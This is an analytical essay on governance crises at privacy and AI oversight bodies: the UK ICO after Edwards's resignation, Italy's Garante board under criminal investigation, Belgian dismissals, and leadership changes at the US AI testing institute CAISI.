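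Jenner & Block argued in August that the resignation had left nobody confirmed in the role responsible for "the most consequential enforcement decisions". This was less of a legal problem than it sounds, because a head of department could sign a fine and Arnold held the remaining powers. The argument is more convincing as a practical one, because a head of department who wants to fine a large technology company can expect an appeal, and would want support from someone who will still be in charge when it is heard.

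Arnold also lacked Edwards's job security, because Parliament's protection against dismissal covered the Commissioner but not a deputy filling in. Arnold was due to become the first chief executive of the new body, on a two-year term, under a chair ministers had not yet chosen. Someone in that position might reasonably hesitate to set a new direction for the AI code or to confront a government department.

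Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, asked how long others at the ICO and in government had known about Edwards's behaviour, why they had tolerated it if they did know, and whether it had affected decisions by Edwards and his staff (Mishcon de Reya, *Further allegations emerge around Information Commissioner’s resignation*, 2026). These questions are not evidence against Arnold. But a deputy who has worked closely with the head knows the office well enough to take over in a day, and that closeness also makes him poorly placed to reassure the public about how the office handled complaints. Someone from outside could have given that reassurance more easily but would have needed longer to take over.

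### How much the scandal slowed the work

Arnold said in June that staff had kept working professionally throughout, and Jenner & Block told its clients in August that existing enforcement had not paused. Both statements are consistent with how the delegation worked, but neither is a measurement, and Arnold had an obvious reason to be reassuring.

The ICO was already struggling, according to figures critics cite. The Record reported that it launched more than 2,000 investigations in 2019 and just over 200 in 2025. More than 3,000 potential cases were still unassigned, including 133 from 2023. According to Jenner & Block, new cases rose by just over a quarter between 2022 and 2025, while open cases more than quadrupled. Over the last two reporting years, the number of unresolved data protection complaints rose by 70%, and the number with no response within the expected three months rose by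 360%.

The number of open cases can grow much faster than the number of new ones because unresolved cases accumulate. An office that receives 105 complaints a month and closes 100 adds 60 to its backlog every year, even if its staff work as productively as before. A backlog like the ICO's takes years to build up, and nearly all of it must have accumulated before Edwards stepped back. Even if the latest complaint figures run to the end of the ICO's financial year in March 2026, they include only about five weeks of his absence.

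The long decline in investigations also makes it hard to measure any later effect of the scandal. If the fall from 2019 to 2025 was steady, the number of new investigations dropped by about a third each year. On that trend, the ICO would have launched only about 140 in 2026 even without a scandal.

Chance also makes any effect of the scandal hard to detect. At the 2025 rate, the ICO would launch about 62 investigations in the 113 days between Edwards stepping back and resigning. If investigations begin more or less independently, chance alone would often move that number up or down by about eight. The scandal would have had to cut new investigations by about a quarter for anyone to be reasonably sure of seeing its effect in the total, and a delay to one very important case would not show up at all.

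Fines are harder still to interpret, because Edwards had chosen to use them less. Under his policy the ICO mostly reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, on the argument that such fines only move public money around. In November 2025 the campaign group Open Rights Group (2025) complained to MPs that Edwards would not reconsider this approach even after the 2022 leak of Afghans' personal data, which it considered the UK's most serious data breach ever. It also pointed to a correlation between the ICO's lack of formal action and a surge in breaches, though breaches might have risen for other reasons. The group complained three months before Edwards stepped back, when he had full use of his powers, so the scandal cannot explain the enforcement record the group objected to.

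Edwards's departure might lead to tougher enforcement. Open Rights Group's director called it an opportunity to appoint a regulator "with teeth". A successor could drop the policy on reprimands more easily than Edwards, who would have had to admit a mistake.

Edwards's conduct may have harmed the office before anyone outside knew about it. If staff were unwilling to challenge him or spent their time avoiding him, their work could have suffered. The behaviour that led to the scandal would then also have contributed to the backlog, separately from any harm from its exposure. This is speculation for now, and it cannot explain any decline before January 2022, when Edwards took up the post.

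There is little evidence on whether the ICO's AI work suffered. The TikTok investigation was already eleven months old when Edwards stepped back and was still open in August. At its last public update, the ICO was still working out how the law applies to recommendation software, which would have been difficult under any Commissioner. Jenner & Block thought there was a realistic chance that the AI code would be delayed, because a new leader might want to review a draft that reflected someone else's views. That forecast was sensible. The deputies could legally keep preparing codes, so any delay would probably have come from uncertainty about what the next leader wanted.

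The most visible delay was to the reform of the ICO. In February Linkomies reported that the government would soon name the new board's non-executive directors, but it did not do so until mid-July. The Record understood that the investigation had contributed to the transition stalling. This is plausible because Edwards was supposed to chair the board, and ministers could hardly have launched it with him in June. It is unclear how many of those five months were due to the scandal.

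### The board that replaced the Commissioner

The plan for an Information Commission predated the scandal, but the original reasons for it are relevant to what happened. In recruitment material for the new board, DSIT said that spreading the Commissioner's responsibilities across more people would make the regulator more diverse and resilient. The law firm CMS expected similar benefits and compared the structure to that of the Financial Conduct Authority.

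The government had named all seven non-executive directors by 15 July, the date of the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026), which lists them. Jenner & Block was therefore wrong to write on 4 August that the government had not yet named them, though it was right that the board did not yet exist. The members took up their seats when the Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, which is why ministers also speak of a new board appointed at the end of September.

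The Information Commission's seven new non-executive directors serve for an initial three years at £25,000 a year, according to Markson (2026), *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*. They include Maggie Carver, a former deputy chair of Ofcom, and Scott McPherson, a former director general in four government departments. The group has a lot of experience of running organisations but none in data protection law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning*. The board will presumably rely on its executives for legal judgement on hard AI cases.

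The Commission has the same powers as the ICO had, but its members are now collectively responsible for decisions, as *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which published it, took over from DSIT as sponsor in the summer's government reorganisation. Edwards also had non-executive directors, but he alone held the powers. If a future chair faced an investigation, the other members would already hold the powers together, and nobody would have to establish that the chair was unable to act. A board can still get into trouble as a group, as happened at Italy's data protection authority.

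The scandal left the new board without a chair. DSIT opened a competition to replace Edwards on 15 July and accepted applications until 19 August, but the search was still going on when the Commission began work. The regulator still had no permanent leader on 26 November, more than five months after the resignation, when DCMS described the board as seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive. Arnold's two-year term as chief executive dates from June 2025, so the Commission may need to replace him soon after a chair arrives.

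Arnold was still running the organisation day to day, as he had been since February. The seven directors could now question him and share responsibility for the largest decisions, which was an improvement on the summer. But they were new to the organisation and did not yet have a chair.

### The Monaghan review

The scandal did cause the culture review, which began as a "lessons learned" process announced by the ICO. After Kendall promised a wider review on 8 July, the ICO said it would commission this jointly with DSIT (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy watchdog says review will be commissioned with tech ministry*). By the time the review started on 26 November, the arrangement looked more independent. Lisa Nandy, the DCMS Secretary of State, had appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to work separately from both the department and the Commission, although the Commission's board was consulted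 on the terms of reference.

Monaghan will examine how the regulator's staff raise concerns and what happens to those concerns, how its leaders answer for their actions, and what behaviour people there treat as normal. She will also look at the regulator's relationship with its sponsoring department. This last part is awkward because DSIT was the sponsor while Edwards was under investigation, but DCMS will receive the recommendations. DCMS previously sponsored the ICO until February 2023, including during Edwards's first year.

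Nandy told Parliament that the review will not reopen the findings against Edwards or make findings about the conduct or performance of any named individual. This limit may encourage staff to speak more freely, since they would not be helping to build a case against a colleague, and it lets Monaghan concentrate on procedures the Commission can change. But it also means Baines's question about who knew will probably get only a general answer. For example, Monaghan could report that complaints did not reach the right people without saying which manager failed to pass them on.

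She also depends on people volunteering to talk to her. The Commission has agreed not to use confidentiality agreements to stop current or former staff from taking part, according to Business Quarter's *Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (2026). The promise covers only the Commission's own agreements, so it would not protect a witness from a private lawsuit like the one Kendall said Edwards was preparing. Staff who heard about that in July may still be wary.

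Monaghan is due to report in the first quarter of 2027. Nandy has promised to publish the report and its recommendations and give them to Parliament, but she did not commit in her statement to accepting the recommendations.

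## What happens when board members under investigation stay in office

Three of the four board members of Italy's data protection authority have stayed in office while Rome prosecutors investigate them for embezzlement and corruption. John Edwards, by contrast, resigned nine days after the UK regulator announced that he had a case to answer.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, is one of Europe's most active regulators of AI services. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the Garante objected to its use of personal data. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), describes restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and on Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Garante also suspended a facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, which had stored the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers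 in a central archive. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* reported that the Garante warned a start-up called Myndoor about software that analysed office chats for signs of psychological stress.

A board of four takes these decisions. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members for a single seven-year term. The current board took office in July 2020, with Pasquale Stanzione as president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as vice-president, and Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza as the other members.

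### From a television programme to a criminal inquiry

In December 2024 *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster RAI, aired a private conversation between a former culture minister, Gennaro Sangiuliano, and his wife. On 23 October 2025 the Garante fined the programme €150,000 for the broadcast. Three days later *Report* showed footage of Ghiglia entering the headquarters of Brothers of Italy, the party of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, shortly before the vote on the fine. *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy* (Pace, 2025) gives both accounts of the visit. *Report* alleged that Ghiglia had met the prime minister's sister, Arianna Meloni, and that she had tried to persuade him to vote for the fine. Ghiglia said he had gone to discuss editorial matters with a newspaper director and had only greeted her.

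Later episodes of *Report* made accusations against the whole board, questioning its expenses and its decision to reduce a fine on Meta over smart glasses. *Report* also said that the law firm Scorza founded had about a dozen clients with matters pending before the Garante. Stanzione called the accusations "totally unfounded" in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione*, and said people were portraying the board as a servant of the government in order to discredit its unwelcome decisions.

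The Garante then had a privacy scandal of its own. On 4 November its new secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, wrote to the head of IT asking for staff emails and records of who had opened which files, apparently to find out who was leaking to *Report*. An IT security manager told the staff, who met later that month and voted unanimously for the entire board to resign. Fanizza resigned instead. The board said it had nothing to do with his request, but *Report* broadcast a recording in which he said he had not acted on his own. Ghiglia replied in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025) that the board had asked Fanizza to investigate the leak by lawful means and had not known about his letter until the staff meeting. His account is compatible with the recording, but it still means the board ordered a search for the source while *Report* was investigating the board.

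Some of the reporting may have been wrong. *Report* and the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano said that all four members had gone into the Garante's offices on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) denied this absolutely, saying that only Scorza had gone in, alone, for a few minutes in the morning, and that he could prove it.

In January 2026 Italy's financial police, the Guardia di Finanza, searched the offices of the Garante della Privacy, the country's data protection authority, on behalf of Rome prosecutors. According to Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, the prosecutors suspect the board members of embezzlement and corruption. The members allegedly claimed expenses unrelated to their work and misused an official car. The board also allegedly let the airline Ita Airways off with a purely formal sanction, while the members received executive-class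 cards worth €6,000 each. In 2022 and 2023 the airline's data protection officer belonged to a law firm founded by board member Scorza, where his wife was still a partner. Stanzione, the authority's president, told reporters that he was calm.

Scorza resigned soon after the searches, though he had said until the day before that he would stay. In a statement on his website, he wrote that he was certain he was not responsible for the alleged offences and considered the outcome unjust. But he thought the country needed a visibly trustworthy authority, and that the staff had a right to expect the members to try everything to restore that trust. He did not blame the journalists or the prosecutors, whose inquiries he called useful, but he objected that an unproven accusation could do so much damage to an independent authority.

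The other members treated their independence as a reason to stay. According to Gagliardi's *Report case, Schlein and Conte*, Ghiglia had already argued in November that politicians could not call the Garante independent and then expect its members to resign when politicians told them to. This is a fair answer to the opposition parties, which were demanding the whole board's resignation, but it is less convincing as an answer to the Garante's own employees, who made the same demand and had no seats to gain from it.

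### Where the inquiry stands

Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reported that the Court of Auditors, which recovers misspent public money, made the first formal financial claim against the four members in June 2026. It accused them of causing about €11,000 of losses in 2021. The claim concerned taxi receipts that did not show the route or purpose, and purchases Stanzione had made at a well-known Roman butcher's. It covered only 2021 because the time limit for that year was about to expire, so claims for later years could follow. The members still had the right to respond.

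The criminal investigators are looking at much larger sums. They say the annual cost of the board's activities rose by 46%, or about €776,000, between 2021 and 2024, which implies an increase from roughly €1.7 million to €2.5 million. Some of that rise is probably innocent, because the pandemic was still restricting travel in 2021. The pandemic does not explain a trip to Japan in 2023 that cost about €80,000, nearly half of it for flights, or the five-star hotels in Rome for members who lived elsewhere. But expensive trips can be legitimate, and investigators would have to show that the members knowingly charged the authority for things unrelated to their jobs.

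Prosecutors were still investigating all four, including Scorza, on 11 November 2026, according to a Corriere della Sera story in Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026). By then the Garante had a new dispute over a proposal, poorly timed whatever its merits, for pay rises of up to €50,000 inside the authority.

The board's term ends on 29 July 2027. Italian criminal cases this complex often take years, so the members could easily finish their terms before a court reaches a verdict.

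### Three members doing the work of four

If the scandal had paralysed the board, it should have made fewer decisions after January 2026. The Garante has not yet published a total for 2026, but it numbers its decisions from the start of each year, so a decision's number shows roughly how many it has made that year. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 luglio 2025* (2025) provides a baseline from before the scandal, when all four members were present. The decisions of 24 February and 12 March 2026 come from the first weeks after Scorza left.

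| Date of decision | Members present | Number in that year's register | Average per week since 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 4 | 413 | 15.1 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3 | 107 | 13.6 |
| 12 March 2026 | 3 | 164 | 16.2 |

The board made 807 decisions in 2025, or about 15.5 a week. At that rate it would have reached number 157 by 12 March 2026, and it reached 164. This is good evidence that the board kept working, but it covers only the first ten weeks of 2026. The register also counts routine complaints the same as major cases, and staff had presumably prepared the files for many of these decisions before the searches.

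The Garante's yearly totals are of limited use for judging how the crisis affected its work. It collected just over €24 million in fines in 2024 and over €37 million in 2025, according to Carli and Gagliardi's *Privacy watchdog*. It also reported 506 corrective measures and 130 inspections for 2025, about as many inspections as in 2024. But *Report* broadcast its first allegations against the board in late October 2025, so nearly all of that year's work came before the crisis. Companies may also pay a fine long after the board imposes it.

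The action against Amazon is more informative, because the Garante carried out all of it, from inspection to decision, after Scorza had left. It inspected a warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, from 9 to 12 February, after media reports about how Amazon treated workers' data. The company used a platform that prompted managers to speak to employees returning from an absence. The prompts were based partly on an algorithm that gave higher scores to short, frequent absences. Managers typed notes about these conversations, and the inspectors found entries about illnesses and strikes, and one about a worker's terminally ill father. Amazon kept the notes for up to ten years after an employee left.

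On 24 February the three remaining members banned Amazon from using these notes, with immediate effect. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) also ordered the company to check its other sites for similar notes and report back within seven days, and banned four cameras near toilets and rest areas. The warehouse employed about 1,822 people. The board acted twelve days after an inspection, which shows that it could still do urgent work against a large company.

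The Garante also fined large companies later in the year. By mid-November it had fined Meta €805 million (Garante Privacy's *Facebook*), more than 20 times the total it collected in 2025. Around the start of December it fined the security company Sicuritalia over €2 million for tracking workers' locations (Garante Privacy's *Geolocalizzazione dei lavoratori, il Garante sanziona Sicuritalia*).

These fines do not settle whether the members showed favouritism in the past. Prosecutors are interested in an earlier case in which the Garante could have fined Meta €44 million, but drastically reduced the fine and then dropped it because delays had taken the case past a legal deadline. The size of the new fine is consistent with the board never having been soft on Meta, but also with it being harsh now to protect its reputation. When members stay in office under investigation, people who distrust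 them can find a bad motive for almost any decision they make.

Missed deadlines may result from corruption, but also from poor organisation or a dispute about which deadline applies. When the Garante fined Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, in 2026, the company objected that the decision came far too late under the law, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. In September, imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported that Italy's highest court of appeal had clarified the deadline rules in three judgments, which should reduce unjustified appeals. If more of the Garante's fines survive in court from now on, that may be due more to these judgments than to the board.

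### The empty seat

Parliament had not replaced Scorza by 2 July, almost six months after he left. That day, Stanzione told both chambers that filling the seat was urgent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. He said the authority needed a fourth member to protect people's rights as well as it could, but in the same presentation reported a busy and productive year. In November, appointments to the Garante were still at a standstill, according to a social media post that Zazoom reproduced.

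The board can work without a fourth member because Italian law gives the president the deciding vote in a tie. With four members, Stanzione needed one ally to win a vote, and the other three had to unite to defeat him. He still needs one ally on a board of three, but two colleagues can now defeat him. The vacancy has not made deadlock more likely and, if anything, has slightly weakened the president.

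The smaller board is less able to handle conflicts of interest. If one of the three members has to withdraw from a case, two people decide it, and one of them will usually be Stanzione, who has the deciding vote. Members who face questions about their relations with companies ought to withdraw more often. The board has also lost an experienced technology lawyer in Scorza, though he might have had to withdraw from some of the cases where his experience was most useful because of his old firm.

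The Garante also depends on the police force that searched it, the Guardia di Finanza, whose specialist privacy unit helps carry out the Garante's inspections. Different officers do the two jobs, so the cooperation could continue without difficulty, but a board member might reasonably feel uncomfortable discussing a sensitive inspection with colleagues of the people examining his hotel bills.

### Why nobody could remove them

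The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection authorities to be fully independent. Under Article 53, a country can dismiss a member of an authority only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. Governments are among the largest users of personal data, and a minister who could dismiss regulators at will could also make them be lenient with the police or the tax office.

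This has already happened in Hungary, which replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this broke EU law, even though Hungary described the change as a reorganisation. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy*, an Italian paper on the independence of the country's data protection authority, the Garante, uses a 2014 ruling by the court to argue that mergers and other reforms should not cut short the current board's term. Abolishing the Garante and creating a new one to get round the rule would therefore probably fail in court.

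The GDPR allows dismissal for serious misconduct and leaves the procedure to each country, but Italy has no workable procedure. When the opposition demanded in November 2025 that the privacy authority's board be dissolved, Il Sole 24 Ore reported that neither the government nor Parliament could intervene. Roberto Zaccaria, a jurist and former president of RAI, thought the only possibility was for three of the four members to resign. Sandro Ruotolo, a member of the European Parliament, found it absurd that Italy had a way to make its head of state resign but not this board.

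Pietro Paolo Gilardino, in Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026), argues that the law has protected regulators from outsiders but not from their own members. European judges have spent years stopping governments from interfering with these authorities, but in his view nobody has paid as much attention to members who abuse their position. He says independence can then become immunity, with prosecutors stepping in only after the damage is done.

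Gilardino goes too far in treating the prosecutors' unproven accusations as evidence of a systemic failure. The system would look quite different if a court acquitted all four members. "Immunity" is also too strong a word for people whose offices the police have searched and against whom the Court of Auditors has made a claim. In June 2026 an administrative court also ordered the Garante, which had previously supplied only summary tables, to give the programme *Report* its detailed expense records for 2024, including credit card statements. The court rejected the programme's three other requests, as Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy* explains.

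His argument is much stronger if it is about speed. Courts and auditors can hold a member of the Garante responsible for past conduct, but neither has provided a quick way to decide whether that member should keep ruling on cases in the meantime. A private company could suspend a manager on full pay for a few months while someone checked the receipts. In the UK, Edwards stepped back voluntarily, and his deputies could use his powers. If all of the Garante's members had stepped back together, it would have had no board to make its decisions.

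Gilardino proposes a European ombudsman, an independent official who would investigate complaints about the ethics and finances of data protection authorities. Authorities would also have to examine one another's spending and conflicts of interest. The ombudsman could not review decisions on privacy cases, so that the authorities stay independent. This could work for complaints about taxi and hotel expenses, but it would be harder for the Ita Airways allegation, because an investigator can hardly judge whether the board sold a lenient decision without asking whether the decision was too lenient.

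The politics of November 2025 are the strongest argument for the existing protection. Opposition parties wanted the board out because they thought it was too close to the government. Brothers of Italy, the largest party in the government, said it favoured dissolving any authority the left had appointed. Both sides therefore had political reasons to remove the same four people before anyone had examined the evidence against them. If a parliamentary majority could have dismissed the board that month, it might have removed some guilty members, but every later board would also have learned that it could lose office after a few weeks of bad television coverage.

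A court could decide instead. The EU already does this for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for its own institutions. The European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask for the Supervisor's dismissal, but the Court of Justice has to find serious misconduct or a failure to meet the conditions of the job. A similar rule in Italy would let politicians start the process but not decide the outcome. It would still need a fast timetable to avoid the same weakness as the criminal inquiry.

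### What Belgium's parliament did with the power

Belgium's parliament does have the power to remove members of the country's data protection authority. Two of the authority's directors, Alexandra Jaspar and Charlotte Dereppe, complained that some of their colleagues were too close to the government. The best-known case was Frank Robben, who ran public bodies that handled Belgians' social security and health data while sitting in the part of the authority that advised on new laws. In 2021 the European Commission began legal action against Belgium because it considered some members of the authority insufficiently independent.

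Jaspar resigned in December 2021, saying that the authority could no longer do its job independently, and Robben later gave up his seat. In July 2022 the Belgian parliament dismissed Dereppe, one of the two people who had raised the alarm, together with the authority's president, David Stevens. Belgian law allowed dismissal only on grounds very close to those in the GDPR, but that wording did not prevent parliament from removing a whistleblower.

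Parliament may have believed that both directors had contributed to a dysfunctional organisation, and removing two opponents together can look even-handed. The removals also ended the deadlock, which Italy has not managed to do. But the next director who discovers a conflict of interest may hesitate to report it after what happened to Dereppe. The Garante's employees were safer when they called for their board to resign, partly because they were unanimous and partly because the board's position was weak.

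### Electing members by a larger majority

Since Italy cannot easily remove board members, several opposition politicians proposed choosing them more carefully. The constitutional lawyer Stefano Ceccanti, a former deputy, suggested requiring each member to win the support of three-fifths of Parliament. Senator Dario Parrini pointed out that Parliament already needs majorities of this size to elect its share of the Constitutional Court's judges and of the council that governs the judiciary.

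In 2020, the current members received far fewer votes than a three-fifths rule would have required. In the 630-member Chamber of Deputies, Scorza received 237 votes (about 38%) and Cerrina Feroni 209 (about 33%), while each would have needed 378. In the Senate, Ghiglia received 123 votes and Stanzione 121, both less than 40%.

These totals understate the members' support because Italy uses a limited vote, in which each deputy or senator can vote for only one candidate even though the chamber is filling two seats. Two candidates cannot both get 60% of the votes under this system, so Parliament would have to change the ballot as well as the threshold. The limited vote also gives the opposition a good chance of winning one seat in each chamber. Meloni often reminded her critics that the board dated from a government of the centre-left Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, and that its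 president came from the Democratic Party's share of the seats. The presenter of *Report*, Sigfrido Ranucci, replied that one member came from Brothers of Italy and another from the League, both of which were in opposition in 2020.

A three-fifths rule would replace this guaranteed division of seats with a negotiation. Ideally, each party would have to find people the other respected. But the parties might instead agree to give each other two seats with little scrutiny of the nominees, which would produce much the same board, approved by larger majorities.

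A three-fifths rule would probably lengthen vacancies too. Even without one, Parliament took until July 2020 to elect the current board, although the previous board's term had expired in June 2019. *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti* (Becchi, 2026) found at least 13 late renewals at nine Italian authorities since 2014, with an average delay of more than eight months. Each authority had at least one late renewal, so Parliament's failure to replace Scorza may have little to do with the scandal. Lucio Malan, who leads the Brothers of Italy senators, objected that nobody had thought of a three-fifths rule when the Democratic Party had the majority.

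Nicola Bernardi, president of the privacy professionals' association Federprivacy, has campaigned against political control of the Garante's board and launched a survey about it in November 2025. A former local delegate of the association accused him of running a political campaign to get a seat himself, according to an Il Fatto Quotidiano story in Zazoom's *Basta politici nel collegio del Garante* (2026). The accusation may be unfair, but excluding politicians would create a practical problem. The people who know most about data protection often advise the companies that the Garante regulates, as Scorza's old law firm did, so a board of specialists would need strict conflict-of-interest rules from the start.

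## When the charge against an overseer is disputed

Strict conflict-of-interest rules protect an oversight body, but they also give a government or company a respectable reason to get rid of someone it dislikes. In April 2026 the US government dropped Collin Burns as head of CAISI, its AI testing institute, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. It would be a serious problem if the institute's head went easy on a former employer, but also a problem if the government was using an old job as an excuse to keep out people from a company it had quarrelled with.

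An accusation against an overseer can be true and still be a pretext for removal. An overseer who padded an expense claim may lose the job over an unwelcome decision, for example, if colleagues who did the same stay in office. Outsiders can seldom prove the motive, but they can often see how the people in charge handled the accusation, which gives some indication of whether they were protecting the institution or using the accusation as a pretext.

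### Four tests

- Is the evidence public? The accused needs at least a specific charge to answer, and everyone else needs enough detail to judge the answer.
- Did someone independent judge it? That means somebody who did not make the accusation and does not gain from the result.
- Does the same standard apply to others? The US health secretary cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed the whole federal vaccine committee in 2025, and such a reason is only convincing if he holds the replacements to it too.
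- Was a lesser remedy available? An overseer with a tie to one company can often sell the shares or recuse, which means staying out of decisions about that company.

An honest employer can fail some of these tests. Much of the evidence against John Edwards at the UK regulator stayed private, partly to protect the people involved. The secrecy was easier to accept because an independent investigator had examined the evidence.

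A failed test should therefore raise suspicion only somewhat. Suppose half of all disputed removals are pretexts, and employers publish their evidence in 60% of genuine cases but only 15% of pretexts. If an employer publishes nothing, the chance of a pretext rises from 50% to 68%. If it also refuses an independent judgement, and employers accept independent judgement at the same rates, the chance rises to 82%. In practice the second increase would be smaller, because an employer with a harmless reason for not publishing the evidence often has the same reason for not showing it to outsiders.

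### Collin Burns and Anthropic

Fortune (2024) listed Burns among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, and Anthropic was his most recent employer when the Commerce Department picked him to run CAISI.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The Washington Post reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason and timeline. MeriTalk, citing the Post, writes that the government asked him to resign.

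The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction retracted that claim.

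The dates may not conflict, since a new employee can start on Monday and still be filling in forms on Thursday. The wording affects how much the government has to explain, because changing one's mind about a candidate is more ordinary than dismissing a serving official. But if the Post is right about why the government rejected Burns, the reason is the same either way.

Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The administration therefore had two possible reasons to object to Burns. It might have feared that he would be lenient with Anthropic's models, or it might not have wanted someone from Anthropic in the job.

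The public record gives little basis for choosing between them. Burns's career was public knowledge, but the department never officially said it was the problem, so he had no charge to answer. The decision reportedly came from the White House, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. The reported objection was to his work at Anthropic, not his work at OpenAI. That may be because the Anthropic job was more recent, but the government also had no comparable dispute with OpenAI.

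Burns could have recused himself from matters involving Anthropic, but he would then have missed some of CAISI's most urgent work. Anthropic had just limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The work he would have missed is the best argument for choosing someone else, but the department could have considered that before it hired him. By MeriTalk's account, the White House acted only once it realised where he had worked.

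If the anonymous sources are right, this looks more like a political removal than the enforcement of an ethics rule. The ethics explanation would have been much more believable if a government ethics official had said that Burns's conflict was too large to manage.

### CAISI after Burns

Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. No one had publicly accused him of anything when he resigned on 20 July, so there is no charge to assess.

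The official explanation, that Fall's appointment was always temporary, is a little hard to reconcile with the announcement in April, when a Commerce spokesman called him the "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Mitchell's report of the announcement mentions no time limit, though Fall and the department could have agreed on one privately.

Axios reported in July that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). He may have more standing in Washington than a CAISI director would, but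 he has a much larger organisation to run.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and the order of events suggests that the cause was White House policy rather than the leadership vacancy. CAISI published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May, eight days after the news that Fall would replace Burns. On 2 June an executive order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining CAISI in.

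By 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had written to two White House officials about reports that the government had ordered CAISI to stop publishing. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that companies and researchers used CAISI's findings, including those on security flaws in Chinese models.

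Fall was in office during all of this and resigned more than three weeks after Budd's letter, so the vacancy cannot have caused the halt. A decision to move testing towards the security agencies is the more likely cause. Fall might have left because his institute was losing its role, though neither he nor the department has said anything to support that.

CAISI's testing seems to have continued into the summer. Mitchell quotes Anthropic as saying, around the time of the export controls on its models, that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the public has no CAISI report to compare it with. It is hard to know how much testing CAISI has done since Fall left, because its publications would have been the main evidence.

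According to the Associated Press story, the institute has several problems besides the missing director. Staff have left, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, and a permanent director with a reputation to protect would be better able than an acting one to keep the findings from being softened.

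### David Sacks's investments

The same administration had been far more relaxed about David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was its chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks, directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures, still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. Policies he was promoting could help many of them.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had already refuted its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman told the newspaper that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that public service had cost him money.

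US law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but the government can waive the rule if it considers the interest too small to affect the official's work. The White House, judging its own adviser, had given Sacks such waivers for both AI and cryptocurrency. The waivers were public, so outsiders could read the government's reasoning. But the public filings did not give the value of the stakes he kept, the most useful figure for checking whether they were small.

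The government treated Burns and Sacks very differently. Burns reportedly lost his post over a past employer, while Sacks kept his despite having current investments. Current investments are usually the more serious conflict because the official can still make money from them. If Burns still held shares in Anthropic, the government could have asked him to sell them, as it asked Sacks to sell some of his investments.

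There is a reasonable case for treating Burns more strictly than Sacks, though the government did not make it publicly. Sacks worked on policy for an entire industry, and a rule that helps hundreds of companies a little would hardly tempt someone with small stakes in each. As head of CAISI, Burns would have judged individual models from a handful of companies, where a bias towards one of them could do more direct harm.

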